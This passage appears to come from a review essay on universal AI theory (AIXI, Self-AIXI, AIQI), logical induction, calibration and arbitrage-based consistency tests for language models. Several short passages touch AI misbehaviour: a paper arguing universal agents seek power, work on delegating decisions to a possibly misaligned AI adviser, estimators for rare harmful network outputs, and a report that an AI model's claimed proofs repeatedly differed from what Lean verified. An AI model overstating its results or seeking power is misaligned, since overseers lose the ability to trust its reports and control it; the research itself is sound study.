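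In all of this work, the unknown is which program produced the data, and Solomonoff's prior ignores how long that program takes to run. But a network has a fixed amount of computation for each symbol. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that a naively designed network would need about *s* layers to simulate a program for *s* steps. Transformers can sometimes find shortcuts, and writing out a chain of thought gives them more steps, but neither helps if the program needs a billion steps and has no shortcut.

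In that case the first of the three conditions fails, because no setting of the weights makes the network compute the mixture. The derivation then implies that the network's loss will be higher than the ideal, but does not determine what probability the network should give to an answer it has no time to compute. The training data in the random-program experiment avoided this problem because the sampler stopped every program after 1,000 steps.

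The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, modifies Solomonoff's prior by giving less weight to programs that take longer to run, which makes its predictions computable. It is a reasonable choice if one expects the world to run on fast programs. But it changes only the weight each program gets, so it can't help a forecaster predict the likely output of a program that they already know produces the data but have no time to run.

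## What has reinforcement learning taken from AIXI?

Reinforcement learning trains agents to collect reward, so AIXI's influence should be easiest to find there. A small line of research builds directly on AIXI, with agents defined as approximations or variants of it, but the methods behind the field's best-known successes have other origins. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including AIXI's creator, Marcus Hutter, acknowledge that universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI.

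Aslanides, Leike and Hutter explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that many leading reinforcement learning algorithms assume an ergodic Markov decision process. In such an environment, the current state and action determine the odds of what comes next, and the agent can always recover from a mistake. Universal reinforcement learning, by contrast, assumes as little as possible about the environment, which makes its theorems more general but its algorithms much harder to run.

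### An approximation that runs

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) introduced the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. The approximation replaces both parts of AIXI that no machine can compute.

Their agent replaces the universal prior with context tree weighting, which computes an exact mixture over sources whose next symbol depends on a limited number of recent ones. The agent's version also conditions on its past actions. Monte Carlo tree search replaces the full search through possible futures. The agent simulates a few hundred futures by sampling from its own model, records the average reward that follows each action, and directs later simulations towards the more promising actions while still sometimes trying others. The model keeps updating inside each simulated future, so the agent can choose an experiment when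 what it would learn is likely to bring more reward than the experiment gives up.

One test was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. When the opponent plays at random, every move is equally good for the current round. But scissors has a one-in-three chance of losing to rock, and the opponent will then repeat rock and lose to paper. Playing scissors until that happens, and then paper, averages a quarter of a point per round, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. To find this strategy, the agent has to discover the bias and plan two rounds ahead.

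Other tasks included tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, a search for a goal on a 4×4 grid, and a version of Pac-Man that shows the player only part of the maze. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, reran rock-paper-scissors, poker and the grid, and note that the agent can play all three optimally given enough computing time. On the grid it looked 12 moves ahead, which allows about 17 million sequences of moves, but Kim and Lee could run only 40 simulations per decision.

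Context trees do not scale to rich observations. The longest context in those reruns was 96 bits, whereas a single Atari screen, even shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, takes more than 50,000. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari games in 2013, trained a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action directly from the screen, with no model of the environment and no Bayesian mixture. Veness and David Silver, who both worked on the AIXI approximation, also co-authored DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the methods have so little in common. AlphaGo and its successors do use Monte Carlo tree search, but that technique dates from 2006 and did not come from AIXI.

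### Predicting one's own actions

AlphaZero and MuZero, two of those successors, plan with tree search and then train a network to predict the moves that the search selected, so the results of planning carry over to later moves. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues observed that this practice worked well but had little theory behind it. They took the idea from practical reinforcement learning and designed a relative of AIXI to give it some theory.

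Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a mixture over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture over policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. The second mixture predicts the agent's own behaviour and updates on the actions it actually takes. After a history *h*, the value of an action *a* is

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi \mid h)\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected future reward in environment ν of taking *a* now and following policy π afterwards, and ω and *w* are the current weights. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. It assumes that it will later act as it predicts it will, whereas AIXI assumes that it will later act optimally.

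A small game shows how this can succeed or fail. In each round, going left pays 6 and ends the round. Going right pays nothing but leads to a second choice, where right pays 10 and left pays nothing. AIXI works through both steps and goes right. Suppose Self-AIXI knows the rules but at first predicts that it is equally likely to go left or right at the second step. It then values going right at 5, takes the 6, and never sees what it would have done at the second step. If going left at the first step paid only 4, it would go right, take the 10, observe itself doing so, and soon value going right at nearly 10.

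Catt and colleagues prove that the gap between Self-AIXI's expected reward and AIXI's shrinks to zero over time, but only if the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the loss after an unusual action must be hardly larger than the loss on the agent's usual path. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases. Kim and Lee call such assumptions unjustified and instead have the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. In the game, a random move to the right would sooner or later bring the agent to the second choice, where it would take the 10 and correct its prediction. With this change, they prove that Self-AIXI's shortfall eventually stays below a chosen margin.

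The experiments in the 2023 paper used context tree weighting. The approximation to Self-AIXI did better than the approximation to AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that universal agents seek power even when it brings no extra reward. Their argument uses a variant of Self-AIXI with an added term that pulls the agent's self-model towards the optimal policy. The original Self-AIXI gives this term zero weight, so the argument as it stands does not apply to it. The paper is purely theoretical.

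### An agent with no model of the world

In February 2026, Kim and Lee introduced their own agent, AIQI, which also does without the mixture over environments and applies Bayesian prediction directly to its future reward. For each available action, it predicts the discounted total reward over the next *H* steps, and it takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random moves. The total for an action is not known until *H* steps later, so AIQI uses many separate predictors, each handling only every *N*th step. This way, each predictor has the full outcome of its last prediction before it makes the next one.

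Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible. The theorem requires extreme settings. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.1, and each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before. AIQI must then act at random no more than once in 10,000 steps, distinguish 10,000 levels of total reward, and use about 1,300 predictors. In the experiments, the version with context tree weighting made random moves at least 1% of the time and used at most 13 levels and 12 predictors, so the theorem does not cover it. Given the same computing time, this version earned more reward than the 2009 agent in all three games. Nobody trained a neural network for this comparison.

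The proof also needs a "grain of truth", which means that the pool of hypotheses must include the true one. This requirement is circular because the truth about AIQI's future reward depends on its future actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee resolve the circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The oracle answers at random where it must to avoid paradoxes. Such an oracle exists mathematically, but it is uncomputable.

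Because AIQI has no model of the world, it can misjudge a move when it learns from another player's experience. Suppose a safe first move always gives a reward of 0.2. A risky first move gives 1 if the player makes no mistakes afterwards and 0 otherwise, and the previous player avoided mistakes one time in ten. After observing that player for long enough, AIQI values the risky move at 0.1 and chooses the safe one. AIXI would work out that the risky move gives 1 if it then plays flawlessly. Kim and Lee prove a general version of this failure.

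### Agents that belong to the world they predict

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 framework from Google researchers, extends self-prediction to several agents. Each agent holds beliefs about whole universes that include its own behaviour, so its actions can be evidence about other agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other player's will defect. An agent that is confident it faces an exact copy of itself expects both to make the same choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

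The researchers prove that such agents, given a grain of truth, converge to behaviour in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. They also construct agents that have the grain of truth, again using reflective oracles. The results are theoretical, and the researchers trained no agents.

### When an action is not evidence

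In other settings, learning from one's own actions is a mistake, and language models are prone to it. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have infection A and half have infection B. The doctors see a laboratory result and always prescribe the matching drug, but the charts leave the result out. A model trained on these charts, and then asked to treat a new patient, can only guess. Say it writes "drug A". If it now reads its own prescription as it would read a doctor's, it concludes

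$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{drug A}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1$$

and continues as if the diagnosis were certain, so it may see no reason to order a test. The right probability is still 50%, because the model chose the drug without knowing anything about the infection. The calculation is correct for charts that doctors wrote, so a model can predict its training data perfectly and still make this error when it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the link between the two choices still holds when the agent itself chooses.

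*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reviews this failure, which Pedro Ortega and colleagues called a delusion in 2021. One remedy is to let the model act during training and observe the consequences. Ortega has also proposed a version of Solomonoff induction that updates on the world's responses but not on the agent's own choices, and proved that the total difference between the agent's actions and the intended ones is then finite. As of May 2026, nobody had tested the proposal.

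The same review connects this theory to a gap between knowing and doing. In the LMAct benchmark, leading models received up to a million tokens of expert demonstrations in six interactive tasks. The models could explain how to play tic-tac-toe optimally but consistently failed to do so, and further demonstrations often did not help or made things worse. On another benchmark, BALROG, models made only modest progress in six harder games. Delusions are just one possible cause of the gap. A tic-tac-toe board has no hidden information, but a model might still take its own weak move as a sign that it is continuing a weak player's game.

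The review described performance on interactive tasks as still brittle in early 2026, but this is now out of date as a general description of models. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have since translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and have found, checked and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Such work requires a system to act on what it knows and respond to the results of its earlier steps. Genewein and colleagues still list robust planning and continual learning among the weaknesses of current models. These successes also do not settle the narrower question of whether late-2026 models play LMAct's games as well as they can explain them.

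### How a bad prior can stop AIXI from learning

A poor choice of universal machine adds a limited number of bits to the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor, and the data eventually correct for it. AIXI lacks this protection because its actions determine which data it sees. In another paper from 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that some universal priors make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy indefinitely, as long as that policy keeps earning a little reward.

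The argument is short. Let ξ be AIXI's usual mixture over environments, and let π be any computable policy, such as never moving. Define $\xi_\pi$ as a copy of ξ in which the first departure from π leads to zero reward forever. Now give the agent the prior

$$\xi' = \varepsilon\,\xi + (1-\varepsilon)\,\xi_\pi$$

with ε equal to 1%. This prior is still universal, since every environment keeps at least a hundredth of its old weight. While the agent follows π, the two parts make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change their weights. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and staying still earns 0.3 per step. Moving is worth at most 0.01 per step by the agent's own reckoning, because 99% of its belief says that moving ruins everything. The agent therefore stays still forever, even if moving would in fact earn 1.

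Used only for prediction, the same prior would lose at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, more than the original. The difference between prediction and action here comes entirely from the agent's control over its own evidence.

Random exploration, as in AIQI, would break the deadlock, but an agent that never stops exploring will eventually try any fatal action available to it. Catt and colleagues note that agents guaranteed to become optimal in every environment also die with certainty. The guarantee still holds because it compares the agent with the best anyone could do from its present position, and nobody could do better from inside an inescapable trap.

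### AIXI as an upper bound

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI to argue that machine intelligence need not stop near the human level. They rely on a measure of intelligence that Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν, and *K(ν)* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and people and present systems score lower.

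They add that AIXI is a learning method, so a fair comparison is between AIXI and a network together with its training algorithm, or between a trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same data. Any lead a specialised system has over AIXI on a narrow set of tasks eventually disappears as the set broadens.

The bound depends on the weights in the formula. If they come from the prior $\xi'$ above, the agent that never moves gets the top score. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. They don't use the score to measure anything. Their working definition of superintelligence is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

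They tentatively conclude that if networks can approximate universal prediction, and prediction can do most of what planning does, as Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest, then pretraining followed by reinforcement learning might go a long way towards general intelligence. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The theorems about Self-AIXI and AIQI concern ideal Bayesian predictors, and they do not bound how badly an agent may act when its predictor is a network that makes errors.

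### Does AIXI have any uncertainty about computation?

AIXI can be uncertain about which program is its environment, but not about what a given program would output. If an environment gives a reward of 1 for correctly naming the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π, AIXI names the digit as soon as it has identified the rule. It never has to decide whether to keep computing or answer now, because it has unlimited computation and runs outside its environment, so computing takes no time and uses no resources.

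Every agent that runs on a computer has to decide how much to compute before it acts, and AIXI has no rule for this. In the 2009 approximation, a person sets the number of simulations in advance.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, contrast AIXI with an agent that is itself a computation inside its environment. Such an agent always has less capacity than the world around it, so it does best by continuing to learn. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep adapting, while deep linear ones adapted better as they grew. They study limits on how much an agent can store and predict, but do not address what it should believe about a calculation it has not finished.

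Self-AIXI comes closer to representing logical uncertainty, because it assigns probabilities to its future actions even though they follow from its own definition. It learns these probabilities from its past actions, much as one might predict digits of π from the frequencies of earlier digits. But it is uncertain in this way only about its own behaviour. Like AIXI, it assumes that the answer to every other computation is available.

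## What has machine learning taken from logical induction?

Machine learning has taken very little directly from logical induction. The work that clearly builds on it is theory about ideal agents, and the practical methods that most resemble it have other origins. Garrabrant and colleagues expected theorists to use logical inductors in place of the perfectly logical reasoners that game theory and economics usually assume. They did not present logical induction as a training method.

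*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that a more practical theory might predict how well a reasoner with limited computation will do, so that nobody would need to run experiments to find out what the theory already predicts. Logical induction could not do this in 2020, because it set no upper limit on what such a reasoner can achieve and gave no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

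### From beliefs to decisions

An obvious way to build an agent from a logical inductor is to choose the action with the highest expected reward according to the inductor's prices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, report that this fails because an agent that never tries an action gets no evidence to correct a wrong belief about its reward. Occasional random actions would help, but they do not think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomize.

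Their theory, which logical induction partly inspired, replaces bets on sentences with competing advice about decisions. In round *t* the agent chooses from a finite set of options and states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get. It then receives the actual reward $r_t$, and both numbers lie between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

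- **No overestimation.** The average of $e_t - r_t$ over the first *T* rounds has no positive limit: for any margin, it eventually stays below that margin.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The total reward in those tests, minus the total promised, must fall without limit.

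Suppose each round offers a choice between a sure payment and a bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent cannot keep estimating less than the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, testing this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average, 0.01 more than promised, so the agent cannot keep estimating less than 0.49 either. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent's estimate is therefore at least the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average, which requires nearly always picking the better option.

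The theory also handles some decisions that refer to the agent itself. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was about to choose and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option nearly every time.

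Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or less if it cannot afford that much. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which lets the agent test it again occasionally. In one version, hypothesis number *i* receives $1/(n i^2)$ in round *n*.

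No hypothesis can go into debt, so the agent's total overestimation can never exceed the total allowance. Over a million rounds, the allowance totals about 24, or 0.000024 per round. But the agent may take an extremely long time to find good advice. The tenth hypothesis needs about $10^{21}$ rounds to save up 0.49 from its allowance alone. Another allowance schedule could change these numbers, but the criterion itself doesn't limit how long the agent can take.

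The agent needs only slightly more time per round than the hypotheses it considers, whereas the published algorithm for logical induction searches by brute force. But the agent considers only the reward in the current round, and the criterion doesn't ensure that its beliefs about related statements are coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could ensure this, and whether the theory can help anyone build better systems.

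### Bets that nothing will settle

Logical inductors handle statements about all numbers poorly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that the logical induction criterion ignores how a general claim relates to its instances, and that it ties the reasoner to one set of axioms without explaining why those axioms should be believed.

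Their alternative turns each contract into a game. The holder of a contract on "some number has property P" may name a finite set of numbers and swap the contract for one that pays if any of them has the property. For "every number has property P", the opponent names the set, and the new contract pays only if all of them have it. Statements that combine several such phrases take several moves, until a computer can check what remains. The price is what traders would pay to play, which need not equal the probability that the statement is true, because a trader might be sure that a number with property P exists but have no idea where to find one. The proposal is theoretical, and it matters here mainly because Pallavi Sudhir later helped lead a practical study of coherence in language models.

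### When can one reasoner trust another?

A logical inductor learns to trust its own future prices. In 2026 two researchers began to work out when one logical inductor may trust another. The first represents people, whose scientific and moral views develop over time, and the second represents an AI system that keeps improving. The researchers want to determine when people can justifiably trust AI, including on moral questions that people are unsure about.

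The project starts from a definition that Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, take from earlier work in philosophy. A person *totally trusts* an adviser if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}\big[\,X \;\big|\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{adviser}}(X) \ge t\,\big] \;\ge\; t$$

for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*. In words, on learning that the adviser expects *X* to be at least *t*, the person expects that too. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that total trust is equivalent to being willing to let the adviser make any decision at all, provided the two have the same values.

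Suppose an adviser gives some projects an 80% chance of success, but the person being advised thinks such projects succeed only 60% of the time. A ticket costs 70 cents and returns a dollar if one of these projects succeeds. The adviser would buy the ticket, but the person would expect to lose 10 cents on it, and so has no reason to let the adviser decide.

Herrmann and colleagues show that delegating every possible decision to an adviser whose values may differ from one's own requires almost perfect agreement. Delegating a limited class of decisions can still make sense when the two are quite misaligned, if the adviser knows enough more. But they assume that both parties are ideal Bayesians, which leaves out the uncertainty people have when an AI system gives them an argument too long to check. The 2026 project tries to restate the results for reasoners who are still working out what follows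 from what they know.

The project is unfinished. Claude Opus 4.8 did much of the mathematics and wrote proofs for the proof checker Lean. Several times, the researchers found large gaps between a claimed result and the one Lean had verified. Even a correct proof would not show that the model describes real people and AI systems well. The model leaves out self-fulfilling predictions and situations in which others have predicted the agent's choice. It also addresses only what an AI system should be trained to do, not whether training would produce a system that does it.

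### Arbitrage tests for language models

Suppose a language model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. A trader can sell a one-dollar contract on each for a total of \$1.10. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the trader pays \$1.00 and keeps 10 cents either way.

Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this kind of guaranteed profit into a measure of incoherence. A trader facing fixed prices could repeat the trade forever, so they use a market maker that moves its price as the trader buys or sells. In the example, the trader pushes the prices to about 55% and 45%, where no guaranteed profit remains. If the model gives a statement probability *p* and its negation *q*, the largest profit the trader can guarantee is

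$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p\,(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

The profit is about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and Paleka and colleagues chose this value as the threshold for a violation. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from one by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057 because errors near zero and one count more heavily.

They used ten checks. Three are that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one, that two phrasings of one question should get the same answer, and that a statement should be no more probable than its consequences. Four more cover combinations with "and" and "or". The last three cover conditional probabilities. For example, the probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of A and B.

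The questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles. They were about events after the models' training data ended. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, several of them tested both with and without a chain of thought. Each model answered related questions separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

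Violations were common. On questions from the forecasting sites, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs and the paraphrase check on 56%. It failed the consequence check 27% of the time.

Forecasters with fewer violations also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. They left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

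| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the basic conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Violations of the negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row suggests that much of the pattern exists simply because better models both score better on the checks and forecast more accurately. The full set of checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general knowledge test did. The conditional check did much better, but it is one of ten, and the sample of forecasters was small.

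Paleka and colleagues tested more directly whether coherence improves accuracy by making a forecaster more coherent. They had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions and replaced its forecasts with the prices the trader would move them to. After four nested rounds with the negation check, violations of that check fell from 43% of pairs to 9%. But the average violation across all ten checks rose by about half, and the Brier score got worse, from 0.185 to 0.201. Repairs based on other checks sometimes improved the score a little, but not reliably. The repairs also take a lot of computation, since one round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question and four nested rounds would take nearly six million.

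A forecaster with no knowledge can also pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly by answering 50% to everything. A logical inductor could not keep doing this, because some trader would profit by betting on the kinds of statement that usually turn out true. The arbitrage test covers only ten fixed relations at a single moment, so it tests for the coherence that the criterion requires but not for the learning it also requires.

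The paper cites the Dutch book argument, Robin Hanson's work on prediction markets and a 2023 study of consistency checks, but not logical induction. Pallavi Sudhir had explained the logical induction criterion in detail ten months earlier, so it may have had some influence. But the Dutch book argument is older than both the paper and logical induction, and is enough to explain the resemblance.

These failure rates are for models from 2024 and may not hold for the far more capable models of late 2026. They also concern only news and public affairs. The same formula would work for mathematical statements, where it is easier to be sure that one statement is the negation of another.

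### Calibration against any sequence of outcomes

Some of the work most closely related to logical induction predates it. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a method for forecasting a sequence of yes-or-no events. Its forecasts are calibrated in the long run even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

A forecaster cannot stay calibrated against an adversary who can predict its forecasts exactly. The adversary can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so forecasts below 50% are always too low and the rest are always too high. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by choosing partly at random, for example between 49% and 51%, so the adversary cannot know whether the forecast will be above or below 50%. After *T* forecasts the calibration error is of the order of $T^{-1/3}$, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as many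 forecasts.

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced defensive forecasting in 2005. Like logical induction, it uses continuity instead of randomness. Before each forecast, a bettor announces how many contracts, *S(p)*, it would buy at each price *p*, where *S* is continuous and a negative number means selling. The forecaster picks a price at which *S(p)* is zero. If there is no such price, the forecaster says 100% if the bettor would buy at every price and 0% if it would sell at every price. The bettor therefore never makes any money. Logical induction needs Brouwer's theorem because it prices many sentences at once. For one event at a time, the forecaster needs only the fact that a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero.

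A well-chosen bettor gives a guarantee with actual numbers in it. Pick *K* tests, each of which assigns every forecast a weight between 0 and 1. One test might pick out forecasts near 80%, with soft edges to keep it continuous, and another might pick out questions about prime numbers. Let $A_j$ be the total of outcome minus forecast so far, weighted by test *j*, and let the bettor buy

$$S(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} A_j\,\varphi_j(p)$$

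contracts, where $\varphi_j(p)$ is the weight test *j* would give the current question at price *p*. The bettor therefore buys where past forecasts were too low and sells where they were too high. When the outcome *y* arrives, the sum of the squares of the $A_j$ changes by

$$2\,(y-p)\,S(p) + (y-p)^2\sum_{j=1}^{K} \varphi_j(p)^2$$

The first term is twice the bettor's profit, which is never positive, and the second is at most *K*. The sum of squares is therefore at most *KT* after *T* forecasts, so no $A_j$ can exceed $\sqrt{KT}$ in size. With 100 tests and a million questions, the limit is 10,000. If a test picks out 100,000 of the questions, the average error on those is at most 10 percentage points. The forecaster only has to keep 100 running totals and search for one price per question.

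Logical induction gives no such number for any particular day. But this form of defensive forecasting needs someone to list the tests in advance, and it needs each answer before the next forecast. In mathematics, answers may take decades or never come. A logical inductor can also use a proof that two open conjectures cannot both be true, whereas these methods treat each event separately.

### Multicalibration

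Multicalibration came out of research on fairness in 2018. A predictor can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about particular groups, if its predictions are too high for some and too low for others. Multicalibration requires the predictor to be calibrated within every group in some collection, and the groups may overlap.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) studies a predictor that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct and was already calibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers that it rated 70–80% likely to be correct, 74.7% were correct. But where the model's chain of thought contained several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. A trader who could read the reasoning would have made money by betting against the first kind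 of answer and on the second.

The usual correction patches the scores one step at a time. For each group and each score *v*, it computes the fraction *u* of cases in that group with that score that turn out true. It then picks the group and score for which $(v-u)^2$ times their share of all cases is largest, and changes the score of those cases from *v* to *u*. Each patch lowers the Brier score by exactly that product. Because the Brier score is always between 0 and 1, at most 1,000 patches can each lower it by 0.001 or more.

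Fedorova and colleagues used another language model to label each chain of thought, for example by whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. For the open model Qwen3-8B on four question-answering benchmarks, adding groups based on these labels to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on new questions by 4.5% to 15.0%. This is a practical benefit of testing predictions with more kinds of trader, though the idea did not come from logical induction.

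| Method | What the forecasts must withstand | Guarantee in finite time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Every polynomial-time trader | None for a particular sentence on a particular day | Intractable brute-force search |
| Online calibration | Any outcomes, grouped by forecast | Error of the order of $T^{-1/3}$ after *T* forecasts | Low, but needs random forecasts |
| Defensive forecasting | A chosen list of *K* continuous tests | Total error of at most $\sqrt{KT}$ on each test | *K* running totals and a search for one price |
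| Multicalibration | Every group in a chosen collection | A chosen tolerance on every group, given enough labelled data | One search through the groups per patch |

The methods in the last two rows need little computation because the list of tests is short. If the tests instead cover every group that some small program can pick out, finding the group with the largest error may be intractable. Much of the difference in computation therefore comes from how large a class of tests each method must pass.

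### Estimates from explicit arguments

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center proposed a different approach to logical uncertainty, with neural networks in mind. Suppose we want to know how often a network will do something harmful on random inputs. If it happens once in a billion inputs, running the network a million times will probably not produce a single case, and a full proof about a large network is usually infeasible.

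"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" proposes a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity *Y* and a set of arguments π and returns an estimate *G(Y | π)*. The arguments are formal, like proofs, but the estimator may treat quantities as independent until an argument shows otherwise.

Suppose a program raises an alarm only if two conditions hold, and each holds for one input in 1,000. With no further information, the estimated chance of an alarm is one in a million. The estimate rises to one in 1,000 if somebody points out that the second condition holds whenever the first does, and falls to zero if somebody shows instead that the conditions exclude each other. Later discoveries can thus move a heuristic estimate in either direction, whereas they cannot invalidate a proof. An estimator for a neural network might track the averages and variances of the units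 from layer to layer, assuming that the units are uncorrelated, and then correct for the correlations that matter.

A logical inductor learns from a track record over many similar questions, whereas a heuristic estimator needs no track record because it works from the structure of the particular network. The heuristic arguments it uses also show where the estimate came from. However, Christiano, Neyman and Xu described properties a good estimator should have without finding an algorithm that has them all.

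In 2024 the three of them, with Jacob Hilton and Andrea Lincoln, proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors:

$$G\big(Y - G(Y \mid \pi) \;\big|\; \pi\big) = 0$$

This resembles a logical inductor's trust in its own later prices. They also considered requiring the error to average zero over some distribution of problems, but ran into obstacles in two test cases.

The same year, Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. One method extrapolated from the model's internal values, in the spirit of heuristic estimation. Another searched for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrected for having searched. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search did best.

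## When are language models calibrated about mathematics, and why?

A model that is unsure of the answer to a mathematics problem has logical uncertainty. Logical inductors become calibrated about such questions in the long run. Whether a language model is calibrated depends heavily on how one measures its confidence. One can ask the model to state a percentage, read off the probability it gives to a particular token, or sample many answers and count how often each comes up. These measures can give very different results for the same model. Base models are well calibrated when researchers count sampled answers, provided the models answer without reasoning first.

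### Confidence as agreement between samples

A language model gives probabilities to strings of text, and many strings can express the same answer, such as "72" and "Natalia sold 72 clips". To get a probability for the answer itself, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses mean 72, the model's answer is 72 and its confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if its answers are right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

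The Apple study used four datasets of questions with open-ended answers. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics. TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge. For most of the mathematical responses, a program extracted the final number or formula and compared the strings. When an answer was a full sentence or the question was factual, another language model extracted the core answer. For factual questions, it also judged whether two answers meant the same thing.

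Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models and versions trained further to follow instructions. The models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Each prompt included five examples that showed the model whether to answer in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought. The tests covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style.

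The calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is always 100% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.4. When base models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated on all four datasets, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. A model can get most problems wrong and still be calibrated, as long as its answers vary enough.

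### Why pretraining might remove easy errors

Nobody trains base models to make these shares match their accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that the two match anyway because a miscalibrated model could reduce its log loss with a simple correction, and pretraining should already have made any correction that is easy to learn.

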